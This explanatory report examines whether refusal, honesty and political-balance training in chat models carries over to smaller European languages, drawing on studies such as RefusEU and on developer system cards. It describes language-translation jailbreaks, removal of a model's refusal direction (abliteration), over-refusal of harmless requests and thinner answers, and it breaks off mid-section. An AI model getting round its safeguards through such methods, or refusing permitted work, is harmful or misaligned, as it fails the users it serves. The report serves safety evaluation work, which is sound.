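# Do safety and honesty training carry over to small national languages and local politics?

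## How safety and honesty training works, and why language might matter

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to refuse help with serious harm, tell the truth, and treat opposing political parties alike. Most of the examples used to teach these behaviours are in English. But people also use the assistants in Latvian, Slovenian, Danish and Hungarian, and ask about parties and elections that English text barely covers. Researchers use the word "transfer" for cases where a model learns a behaviour in one language or setting and also shows it in another where it wasn't trained to. Whether safety and honesty transfer to smaller national languages and a small country's politics depends a good deal on how the training works.

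### Three stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer collects a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict the next word fragment. The model learns nearly everything it knows at this stage, including Slovenian grammar, the names of Danish ministers and the chemistry of explosives. A pretrained model has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them.

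The model learns that habit through instruction tuning, in which the developer trains it on written examples of requests and good replies, including some refusals.

Preference training then works on pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to score replies and then train the assistant to earn high scores. Rafailov and colleagues did away with the separate scorer in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO for short, makes the preferred reply more likely than it was at the start and the rejected reply less likely, without letting the model drift far from where it began. For a single pair, training tries to shrink this quantity:

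$$
-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)
$$

*x* is the request, *y_w* is the preferred reply and *y_l* is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this copy acts as an anchor, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model moves probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one.

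The formula has no term for language. If every pair is in English, training raises the probability of English refusals to English requests, and it affects Latvian requests only indirectly, because the same network processes both languages. Developers can also write pairs in other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) did this for twelve European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, with a refusal as the preferred reply to every harmful request.

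The three behaviours draw on these stages differently. Refusal comes almost wholly from the two later stages, since web text holds few examples of an assistant politely declining. For truthfulness, pretraining supplies the facts, while later training can teach a model to admit ignorance or correct a false premise but is a poor way to fill large gaps in knowledge. Even-handedness also draws on both, because what a model can say about a party depends on what people wrote about it online, while the habit of giving each side a fair hearing comes from tuning. The stages also differ in how many languages they cover. Mustafa and Wu (2026) note in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that models learn their languages mainly in pretraining, while the data for safety tuning are largely English.

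### What counts as a mid-resource language

A mid-resource language has a standard written form and a fair amount of digital text, but far less than English, German or French. The usual measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses figures of about 41% for English and 6% for German. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) lists shares of the September 2025 crawl for many smaller languages, including 0.44% for Danish, 0.16% for Lithuanian and 0.13% for Slovenian. Latvian is not on that list, but *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (W3Techs, 2026), which counts sites rather than pages, gives 0.1% for Latvian, the same as for Slovenian and Estonian.

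Even a tenth of a percent of the web is a lot of text. *FineWeb2* (2025), a cleaned collection of web pages for pretraining, holds about 5.4 billion words of Latvian and 7.7 billion of Slovenian. That is probably enough for a model to learn grammar, but it may contain little about any particular coalition agreement.

Researchers disagree on which languages count as medium-resource. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, use a common rule that a language is high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. *EuroAlpaca* (2026), a set of training instructions in 50 European languages and regional varieties, sorts languages by their amount of clean text, and its middle tier runs from 100 million to 5 billion tokens (word fragments). *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search,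 treats class 3 on a six-class scale of resources as the middle. Krasnodębska and colleagues use only two groups, with Polish and Czech in the lower one.

| Language | Share of pages (Vaughan) | Tier by the 1% and 0.1% rule (Yoo and colleagues) | Tier in *EuroAlpaca* | Group in Krasnodębska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 1.66% | high | high | low |
| Danish | 0.44% | medium | high | – |
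| Slovenian | 0.13% | medium | medium | low |
| Estonian | 0.12% | medium | medium | – |
| Maltese | 0.004% | low | medium | – |

A finding about "low-resource languages" may concern Yoruba or Polish, which Burkert and colleagues place in their top tier beside English. The term also covers different kinds of shortage. Mustafa and Wu distinguish a lack of text from a lack of tests and of institutions able to build them. Many European languages have a reasonable amount of text but almost no safety tests.

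### Why the training might carry over

The argument that safety training carries over between languages depends on how models represent requests internally. A model converts each request into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and erasing it, a procedure known as abliteration, largely stops the model from refusing. If a request for bomb-making instructions produces much the same activations in Latvian as in English by the point where refusal is determined, English refusal training would affect both. Honesty training could carry over in the same way if languages also share an internal signal that a statement is false.

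Yoo and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether models represent refusal the same way across languages. Earlier researchers found that refusal directions were nearly parallel across 14 languages, and that directions taken from English increased refusals in other languages. But a team working on four African languages found the English refusal signal only weakly preserved. Yoo and colleagues measured a broader direction, which separates a model's ordinary helpful-assistant state from its role-playing states, in 31 languages in the Chinese model Qwen3-32B. They compared directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Similarity to English averaged 0.85 for high-resource languages, 0.78 for medium-resource and 0.58 for low-resource, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs.

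On those numbers, a mid-resource language is much closer to the high-resource group than to the low-resource languages, which is mildly encouraging for Slovenian or Danish. But the numbers describe directions inside one model, and similar directions do not guarantee similar behaviour. Chinese scored only 0.62, despite its large share of the web.

### Three reasons it might fail

**Weak comprehension.** A model that misreads a request cannot judge whether it is harmful. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality closely follows a language's share of the web (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that share). They also found that fluent output hides gaps, since models that translate competently did little better than chance at spotting grammatical errors chosen to be hard. If weak comprehension is the problem, models should also do worse on harmless tasks, and extra safety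 examples should help little until the model knows the language better. Shen and colleagues saw roughly that in *The Language Barrier* (2024), where safety training on translated data helped in high-resource languages but hardly at all in low-resource ones. Those models were far weaker than today's, though, and Burkert and colleagues find that the penalty for small languages is shrinking with each new release.

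**Refusal tied to English.** In this case, the model understands a harmful request in Latvian and answers it competently, because training has tied refusal to English wording rather than to the harm. Unlike a model with weak comprehension, it should write good Latvian and help competently with both ordinary and harmful tasks. This failure should also be easier to fix, since training on a modest number of refusals in Latvian, or in several related languages, might be enough.

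To say who may vote in an Estonian local election, a model needs to have seen the rule, preferably the current version. Refusal training and general fluency can't make up for a missing fact. When text is scarce, anyone who publishes a lot of it also supplies a larger share of what a model learns from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb2, and 7.0% of those in Serbian in Latin script, to state media. Shares like these matter for even-handedness as much as for accuracy, though they depend partly on which sites the crawler reached and which pages the filters kept.

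Asking the same question in different languages helps separate the causes of failure. Suppose a model gives a wrong account of a Latvian party's programme. If it is equally wrong in English, the likely cause is missing knowledge. If it is right in English and wrong in Latvian, the problem is the language, and a harmless Latvian task of similar difficulty will show whether the model has trouble understanding Latvian. However, a model may have learned a fact only from Latvian text and fail to retrieve it when asked in English, which makes the effects of scarce information and language hard to separate. Missing local knowledge matters less for refusals, since a recipe for a nerve agent is the same everywhere, but it still matters when requests involve local slurs, euphemisms and conspiracy theories.

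### What the tests measure

The standard measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Language consistency is the share of answers in the language of the question. The attack success rate can mislead when read without the other two, as an invented example shows. Testers put 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in Slovenian to three models.

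| | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Language consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 5% | 98% |
| Model B | 2% | 60% | 97% |
| Model C | 2% | 3% | 40% |

Model A is the one to deploy, even though it has the highest attack success rate of the three. Model B refuses most of what a Slovenian might reasonably ask. Model C gives most of its answers in another language, perhaps because it defaults to English or because it doesn't understand the request, and a model that doesn't understand a harmful request will seldom help with it. Model C's attack success rate could well rise if its Slovenian improved.

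Despite this, only 5 of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed measure over-refusal systematically. Counting refusals also misses cases where the model answers but is less helpful. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compare a safety-trained model with a copy whose refusal direction has been removed. They give both versions harmless requests that merely sound dangerous and record how often a judge finds the copy's answer more helpful. Both versions know the language equally well, so the comparison should largely separate the effect of safety training from that of weak Thai or Korean. The copy's advantage was usually larger outside English, and much of it came from the safety-trained model giving thinner answers rather than refusing. In some cases the advantage was small because the safety training had failed to take effect. Yoon and colleagues tested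 no smaller European language.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that tests on harmful prompts that score only refusal or compliance also miss cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise. It adds that broken grammar in a language the model handles poorly can be mistaken for a safety result.

Honesty and political balance need different measures. For honesty, testers usually report the rate of hallucinations per answer or per claim. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the text given to the model does not support. Political balance, or even-handedness, means treating opposing parties and positions with equal accuracy, quality and willingness to help, and it has no single agreed measure. One common approach borrows from voting advice applications, which are published questionnaires that match a voter's answers to the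 recorded positions of parties.

### Translated tests and model judges

Most multilingual tests begin in English. The advantage is that if the Danish and English versions ask the same thing, any difference in the answers must come from the language. But the versions often don't ask the same thing. Mustafa and Wu report that the SafetyBench team, which was building a test in Chinese and English, found that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe material and sometimes altered it. The team changed translators, but still dropped the whole category of sensitive topics because the right answers to political questions differed between the two languages. In another benchmark, LinguaSafe, 71% of the Bengali translations contained errors before refinement and 12% afterwards.

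If a translation softens the attack prompts, the attack success rate falls for reasons unrelated to the model. An overly formal translation can also make a model look safer than it is, because Indonesian researchers found models safer on formal prompts than on colloquial ones. Translated tests also keep the English test's choice of topics. A faithful Latvian translation of a question about American voter registration tests the model's Latvian, but not its knowledge of Latvian election law.

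The grading is often automatic too. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, and a guard model is one trained specifically to label text safe or unsafe. Krasnodębska and colleagues use two guard models and a third model, GPT-4o-mini, when the two disagree. Automatic grading makes it practical to grade tens of thousands of answers, but a judge must be at least as good in the language as the model it grades, and judges are weakest in the languages with the least text. Mustafa and Wu cite one guard model, WildGuard, that scored 79% on Singlish and 2% on Tamil (on F1, which combines missed harms with false alarms). If a judge misses harmful answers in Latvian, the results will make Latvian look safe. Judges can also flag safe answers as harmful, and some favour text from their own model family. Burkert and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having models translate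 out of English and back, so that the judges only compare English with English. That method can't be used to grade a refusal or a voting recommendation, so spot checks by native speakers remain the main safeguard there.

### How English the evidence is

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were in English only and 10 in Chinese only. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each, and the remaining 16 combined English with other languages. Swedish was the only smaller European language with a dataset of its own, though one collection covered 106 languages through machine translation from English.

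Research papers also favor English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the lead of English-only work grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Of the 24 leading models they checked, only 5 came with any report of multilingual safety training. Developers of the others may have done such training without reporting it, but outsiders have little evidence either way. According to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, a 2026 position paper, safety work outside English tends to come later, rely on translated data, and involve fewer human raters and less adversarial testing. Yong and colleagues also report that training a model to avoid toxic language transfers better between languages than training it to refuse, so some parts of safety training may carry over better than others.

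In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, the broadest recent synthesis, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records. They conclude that safety training designed around English does not generalise reliably, that translated benchmarks miss harms rooted in local culture, and that adapting a model to a new language can itself weaken its safeguards. They attribute the failures of transfer to uneven pretraining, too little preference data written natively in the language, and poor transfer of the internal representations of safety. The first amounts to weak comprehension, and the other two fit the explanation that models learn refusal as a habit specific to English. They say little about missing local facts, since the studies deal with harmful content far more than with elections or parties.

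It is uncertain how far this applies to mid-resource European languages. Lemofouet and colleagues searched by name for Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, but not for any European language, and they concede that broad groupings can hide differences between languages. The best-known result they cite is a 79% success rate against GPT-4 in 2023, achieved by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Slovenian's share of Common Crawl is about ninety times that of Scottish Gaelic.

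## Refusal training tested in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested how far refusals carry over to languages such as Slovenian and Latvian. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in six large languages (English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese) and six smaller ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). They retrained two models on different mixtures of those languages and compared the results. Because they chose the training data, they could check whether English refusals alone are enough, which is hard to learn from a finished commercial model.

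### How the dataset was made

Each question in RefusEU combines a harm category, a specific activity and, where it fits, a style of asking. The 14 categories come from Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, and range from weapons and fraud to self-harm and election offences. The ten styles include youth slang, deliberate misspellings and posing as a scientific authority. The researchers translated their instructions and starting examples from Polish, then had an open model write new questions directly in each language. This avoids the softened wording that translating the questions can introduce. But the method is the same for every language, so a Latvian election question is likely to be about falsifying a vote count rather than about Latvian parties.

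The researchers generated over 100,000 candidate questions per language and kept only those that two guard models both labelled unsafe. For each question, Llama 3.1 70B, instructed to refuse, wrote the preferred reply, and a version of the same model that no longer refuses wrote the rejected one. After more filtering, each language had 2,889 pairs for training and 1,400 prompts for testing, 100 in each category.

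One researcher then checked 100 examples per language after machine translation into English. All 1,200 preferred replies were safe refusals. The rejected replies were supposed to be dangerous, but only 63 of 100 were judged so in Latvian and 57 in German, compared with 96 in Polish. A pair teaches the model less about what to avoid when its rejected reply is harmless.

### Models as their developers released them

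Before retraining anything, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 as Meta released it, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also tested five other open models, which anyone can download. These are the attack success rates in four of the twelve languages.

| Model | English | Polish | Slovenian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 2.3% | 33.7% | 34.6% |
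| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.7% | 5.2% | 23.4% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.1% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 37.6% | 35.6% | 42.5% | 31.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.4% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The small Llama gave harmful answers to about 8 of the 1,400 English prompts and about 484 of the Latvian ones. The large Llama gave 46 harmful answers in English and 79 in Latvian. The larger Qwen model also did much better than the smaller one in Slovenian and Latvian. Mistral Nemo answered more than a third of the harmful prompts even in English, so it had little refusal behaviour to carry over.

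One possible reason for Llama's gap is that Meta didn't safety-tune the models for the smaller languages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists eight supported languages and warns that Meta has not "optimized or safety tuned" the models for others. The eight include all six of RefusEU's large languages and none of the smaller ones. So the comparison can't show whether Llama does worse in Slovenian because the language has a small share of the web or because Meta left it out of safety training.

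Polish could help separate the effect of web text from that of official support, because it has plenty of web text but no official support. But the paper gives two Polish figures for the small Llama, 2.3% in its main results and 13.2% in its comparison of open models. The first would mean that refusals carried over to Polish almost completely, and the second that they clearly didn't. The Latvian figure is 34.6% in both places, and the Slovenian figures are 33.7% and 29.5%, so the gaps for those two languages are large whichever results are right.

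An older study found a less consistent relationship between web share and safety. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) gave five leading models of the time 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 gave harmful answers more often in languages with a smaller share of the web. On the curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers, the rate is roughly 4% for English and 9% for Latvian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear trend. None of the five models refused harmless prompts significantly more often in smaller languages.

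Kanepajs and colleagues translated the prompts with Google Translate, which changed the meaning of some. A Latvian speaker checked 19 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had answered and found that 2 had become harmless in translation. In one, a question about how to take advantage of marginalised groups in business had become a question about how to use those groups' advantages.

### Is English-only training enough?

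For their main experiment, Krasnodębska and colleagues took versions of the two Llama models that other developers had modified to remove refusals, and used DPO with four mixtures of languages to teach them to refuse again. The table gives average attack success rates for the six large and six smaller languages.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, large languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, large languages | 70B, smaller languages |
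|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Balanced, all twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

In the 70B model, English-only training cut harmful answers in the smaller languages from 68.7% to 9.1%, so most of the refusal behaviour carried over. Balanced training cut them to 0.8%. The rate after English-only training varied widely by language. It was 2.1% in Polish, 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. In Slovenian, that means about 277 harmful answers out of 1,400, compared with about 21 after balanced training.

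The balanced mixture has twelve times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage may come from quantity. Quantity is probably not the main reason, though. A model trained on too few examples should also do badly in German and French, but English-only training left rates of just 1.4% and 0.4% there. Training also transferred from the other languages to English, where the mixture without English lowered the large model's rate from 81.1% to 2.4%.

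The 8B model gave the opposite result. Its attack success rate in the smaller languages was 3.3% after English-only training and 6.0% after balanced training, the worst of the four mixtures. In the paper's main table of results, balanced data gave this model the lowest rate in the large languages but the highest across all twelve. This contradicts the paper's text, which reports that balanced data gave the lowest rates for both model sizes. The dataset's project page, published by the Polish research institute NASK, repeats the claim. On RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic text, the results were consistent with the table: the 8B model's rate in the smaller languages was 0.4% after English-only training and 2.2% after balanced training.

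RefusEU's case against English-only training therefore depends on the 70B model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence, from other small models, that English-only training can be much less effective than multilingual training at that size too. The study used mostly non-European languages and retrained only a small, selected part of each model. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, the average attack success rate for Google's Gemma-2-9B was 3.9% after English-only training and 2.3% when other languages were added. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 23.4% and 8.3%.

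Miao and colleagues also left out one language at a time to test whether safety training in the others would carry over to it. With no Hungarian safety examples in training, Gemma's rate of harmful answers to Hungarian prompts still fell from 9.2% to 4.4%. This is useful evidence of transfer to a mid-resource language, although it comes from one model and GPT-4o graded the answers.

### When answers leave the user's language

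The small Llama had good results with English-only training, but it also began answering often in the wrong language. As released, the model almost always answers in the language of the question. After English-only training, fewer than half of its answers to prompts in the smaller languages were in the right language. The figure was 44% for Slovenian and 23% for Slovak. With balanced training, the average was about 70%. The large model stayed close to 100% in the smaller languages under every mixture, so answers in the wrong language cannot explain its results.

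Krasnodębska and colleagues do not report which language the stray answers were in. Many were probably in English, though language-identification software could also mistake a short Slovak refusal for Czech.

The drift makes it hard to say which mixture made the small model safer. After English-only training, the model gave about 328 answers in Slovak and 51 harmful answers, counting all languages. After balanced training, it gave about 875 answers in Slovak and 129 harmful answers, counted the same way. If all the harmful answers were in Slovak, about 15% of Slovak answers would be harmful in both cases. The true shares are unknown, but English-only training could appear safer in Slovak only because the model answered in Slovak less often.

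The researchers also trained the small model on each language separately, with the same number of examples each time. These are some of the results from testing those models on Slovak prompts.

| Language used for training | Harmful answers | Answers in Slovak |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9% | 8% |
| English | 3.6% | 23% |
| German | 4.4% | 10% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 48% |
| Czech | 6.1% | 25% |
| Polish | 8.5% | 27% |
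| Latvian | 18.4% | 16% |
| Portuguese | 23.7% | 71% |
| Italian | 25.3% | 79% |

After safety training in French, the model gave few harmful answers, but 92% of its answers were not in Slovak. Training in Italian or Portuguese kept it answering in Slovak most of the time, but about a quarter of its answers were harmful. This trade-off between safety and answering in Slovak did not hold for every language, since the model did badly on both after training in Latvian.

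The safest open model in the comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, nearly always refuses with the same short English sentence, and only 6% of its answers to Slovenian prompts were in Slovenian. An English refusal is good enough for a malware request, but not for a person writing in Slovenian about suicide, who may need to be directed to help in a language they can read.

### Transfer between related languages

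Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Polish and Czech. Their results for Spanish and Portuguese support this well. When the small model was trained on Spanish, 1.9% of its answers in Portuguese were harmful, and when it was trained on Portuguese, 2.1% of its answers in Spanish were. About 95% or more of the answers were in the right language, so the model was refusing in Portuguese and Spanish rather than switching to English.

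The Polish and Czech results are weaker evidence because only about a quarter of the answers were in the language of the question. After training on Czech, 3.9% of answers to Polish questions were harmful, barely more than the 3.4% after training on Polish itself. After training on Polish, 5.6% of answers to Czech questions were harmful.

Lithuanian and Latvian, the two Baltic languages in the set, don't fit the rule. Training on Lithuanian left 13.8% in Latvian, and training on Latvian left 18.0% in Lithuanian. Training on English did far better, leaving 6.2% in Latvian and 3.4% in Lithuanian. In Latvian, it also did better than training on Latvian itself, which left 8.1%. Language drift doesn't explain this, because the English-trained and Latvian-trained models both gave just over half of their answers in Latvian.

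How well the model already knows the training language may matter more than how closely the languages are related. On short writing tasks, the small Llama as released scored 2.2 out of 5 for correctness in Latvian and 4.5 in English. If it barely understands the Latvian examples, it can learn little from them about harm in general, and after Latvian training, 35% of its answers in English were still harmful. The Latvian pairs were also of lower quality, with more harmless replies on the rejected side, but the German pairs had the same flaw, and German training left only 3.9% harmful answers in English.

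A developer with a small model and only 3,000 examples might therefore make it safer in Latvian by training on English examples rather than Latvian ones. This might not be true of a model that handles Latvian well, and the researchers did not repeat the single-language runs on the 70B model.

### Effects on knowledge and writing

Krasnodębska and colleagues used Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to check whether safety training damaged the models' other abilities. Across the languages tested, the 70B model averaged 73.0% before safety training and between 72.7% and 72.9% afterwards. The 8B model averaged 52.4% before and between 52.0% and 52.4% afterwards. Of the six smaller languages, the exam exists only in Polish, Czech and Lithuanian, so the results don't cover Slovak, Slovenian or Latvian.

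The researchers also gave the models 50 short writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had a larger OpenAI model grade the answers from 1 to 5. In the smaller languages, balanced training lowered the 70B model's correctness from 4.15 to 3.31, although its fluency rose. In Latvian, correctness fell from 4.04 to 2.58. This kind of damage can easily go undetected on a multiple-choice exam, because the model doesn't have to write in Latvian to choose an answer.

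One possible cause is over-refusal. Every preferred reply in the training data was a refusal, so the model may have started to decline or hedge harmless requests. The RefusEU test contains no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether this happened. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers newer open models, measures refusals of harmless requests separately for each language.

The researchers also tried translating each writing task into English for the 8B model and translating its answer back. This gave better scores in the smaller languages than asking the model directly, even with the standard release, which suggests that the 8B model struggles in these languages in large part because its command of them is weak. The 70B model gained little from translation.

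### Degrees of transfer in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Some languages of the former Soviet Union have far less digital text than Latvian. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B in three of them: Belarusian, Tajik, and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in the Russian region of Bashkortostan. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

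Belarusian is the most relevant of the three languages here. It is in class 3 on the six-class scale of language resources, which some researchers treat as the middle, while Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1. Ivanova also found that the model represents harmful requests in Belarusian much as it does in English, and relies on largely the same internal signal to refuse them. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model separates harmful from harmless requests poorly, and the signal matches the English one much less well. Miao and colleagues found that models share some internal mechanisms for refusal across languages, and tend to be safer in languages that share more of these mechanisms with English.

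Transfer therefore seems to be a matter of degree. A model can use most of its English refusal mechanism in another language and still let through five times as many harmful requests as in English. Belarusian may also benefit from being close to Russian, which Latvian and Hungarian are not. Even so, the same Qwen model gave harmful answers to only about 5% of RefusEU's Slovenian prompts and 4% of its Latvian ones. Refusal in those two languages may be closer to English than it is in Belarusian, but the prompts and graders differ too much for a firm ranking.

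The Bashkir and Tajik figures probably overstate the danger. Ivanova counts any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even a confused reply that wouldn't help a criminal. On the stricter measure of attack success, the Belarusian rate was about 16% rather than 24.7%. Ivanova translated the prompts with Google's software, and the manual check relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than fluency in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The grader was WildGuard, the guard model that did badly on Tamil.

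### Synthetic prompts, ageing models and automatic grading

Language models wrote all of RefusEU's questions and replies. Krasnodębska and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text may miss features of real conversations. A Slovenian user, for example, might mix in dialect, use a local euphemism or approach the subject over several messages. The test still shows whether a model refuses blunt requests for help with well-known crimes, and a model that complies with these in Latvian is unlikely to refuse subtler ones.

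Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, and today's leading models are much stronger in small languages. The difference between the 8B and 70B versions and the lack of a clear trend in the 405B version give some reason to expect smaller gaps in better models. But the retrained 70B model was the one in which English-only training fell short in Slovenian, so greater capability does not guarantee that English refusals will carry over. The researchers also report only one training run per mixture, so small differences between mixtures are hard to trust.

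Automatic grading is the most serious weakness for the smaller languages. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guard models that graded the answers, has no official support for any of the six smaller languages. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page lists the same eight supported languages as Llama itself. The grader's mistakes could make the published gap between Latvian and English either too narrow or too wide. The same two guard models also chose the training examples, so the retrained models may have learned to produce answers that these particular graders accept. Polish researchers have built safety classifiers for Polish, which could be used to check the Polish results. The published human audit covered only the dataset, not the models' answers.

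## What OpenAI and Anthropic test and promise outside English

Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained models that anyone can download. But most people in small countries use closed assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which outsiders can question but can't inspect or retrain. Much of what the public knows about these assistants' refusals comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

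### Refusal tests in seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 dates from 1 September. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is the version for the general public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on 9 November, so the September results are one release old.

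Anthropic tested the model with harmful and harmless requests from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Of these, only English and French are among the EU's 24 official languages. The other 22 include German, Spanish and Polish as well as Danish, Hungarian, Slovenian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian.

Anthropic ran each test in two settings. Through the API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude, the model received no extra instructions. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, it received a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. The table converts Anthropic's results into attack success rates and over-refusal rates.

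| Model | Attack success, API | Attack success, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Some of the API failures are mild. In one, the model declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make injection safer, and the grader counted that as harmful. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs.

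These figures are averages over all seven languages, which limits what they show about any one of them. If every language had the same number of prompts, the claude.ai average for Fable 5.1 would put Hindi's rate at only about 3.3% even if all the harmful answers were in Hindi. The API average is high enough that, under the same assumption, six languages could be at 3% and the seventh at 19%.

This offers some indirect reassurance about smaller European languages. Arabic, Hindi and Korean each make up less than 1% of Common Crawl, which makes them medium-resource by Yoo and colleagues' rule, like Danish and Slovenian. If refusals hold up in those three, a model can evidently refuse reliably in a language with a small share of web text. But Hindi and Arabic have hundreds of millions of speakers, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to train for them that it lacks for Slovenian. Llama 3.1 also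 did well in the languages that Meta had tuned for safety and badly in several that it hadn't. Russian is directly relevant to Latvia and Estonia, where many people speak it at home.

A ministry or bank in Ljubljana that builds a chatbot on the API doesn't get the claude.ai system prompt, so it has to write any similar instructions itself. The difference can be large. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases on the API and 94% on claude.ai, though with wide margins of error (14 and 7 percentage points). Anthropic doesn't state which languages it used for those conversations. The claude.ai prompt is also partly tailored to American users. For eating disorders, it directs Claude to refer users to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation that is of little use to someone in Slovenia.

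Anthropic tests Claude's abilities in far more languages than it tests its refusals. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across 42 languages on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With a score that high, weak comprehension is probably no longer the main obstacle in a language like Czech or Lithuanian. But an average can hide low scores in individual languages, and the exam measures knowledge rather than refusals. Anthropic also warns that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

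OpenAI's main safety claim for GPT-6 Astra is that it resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including over longer tasks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and translating a request into a small language can itself serve as one, so the improvement might help in those languages. The claim is still much weaker evidence than a refusal rate measured in Estonian would be. The 2024 tests by Kanepajs and colleagues in all 24 EU languages are more direct evidence, but the Claude and GPT models they covered are now several generations old.

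### Political balance, tested on American debates

Anthropic's test of even-handedness has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The prompts in each pair take opposing sides. One might be a request for an essay in favour of stricter immigration rules, and the other for an essay in favour of looser ones. Another Claude model checks whether the two replies are comparable in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other viewpoints, and whether the tested model refused. Refusals need to be counted separately because a model that declined both essays would be treating the two sides equally while helping neither.

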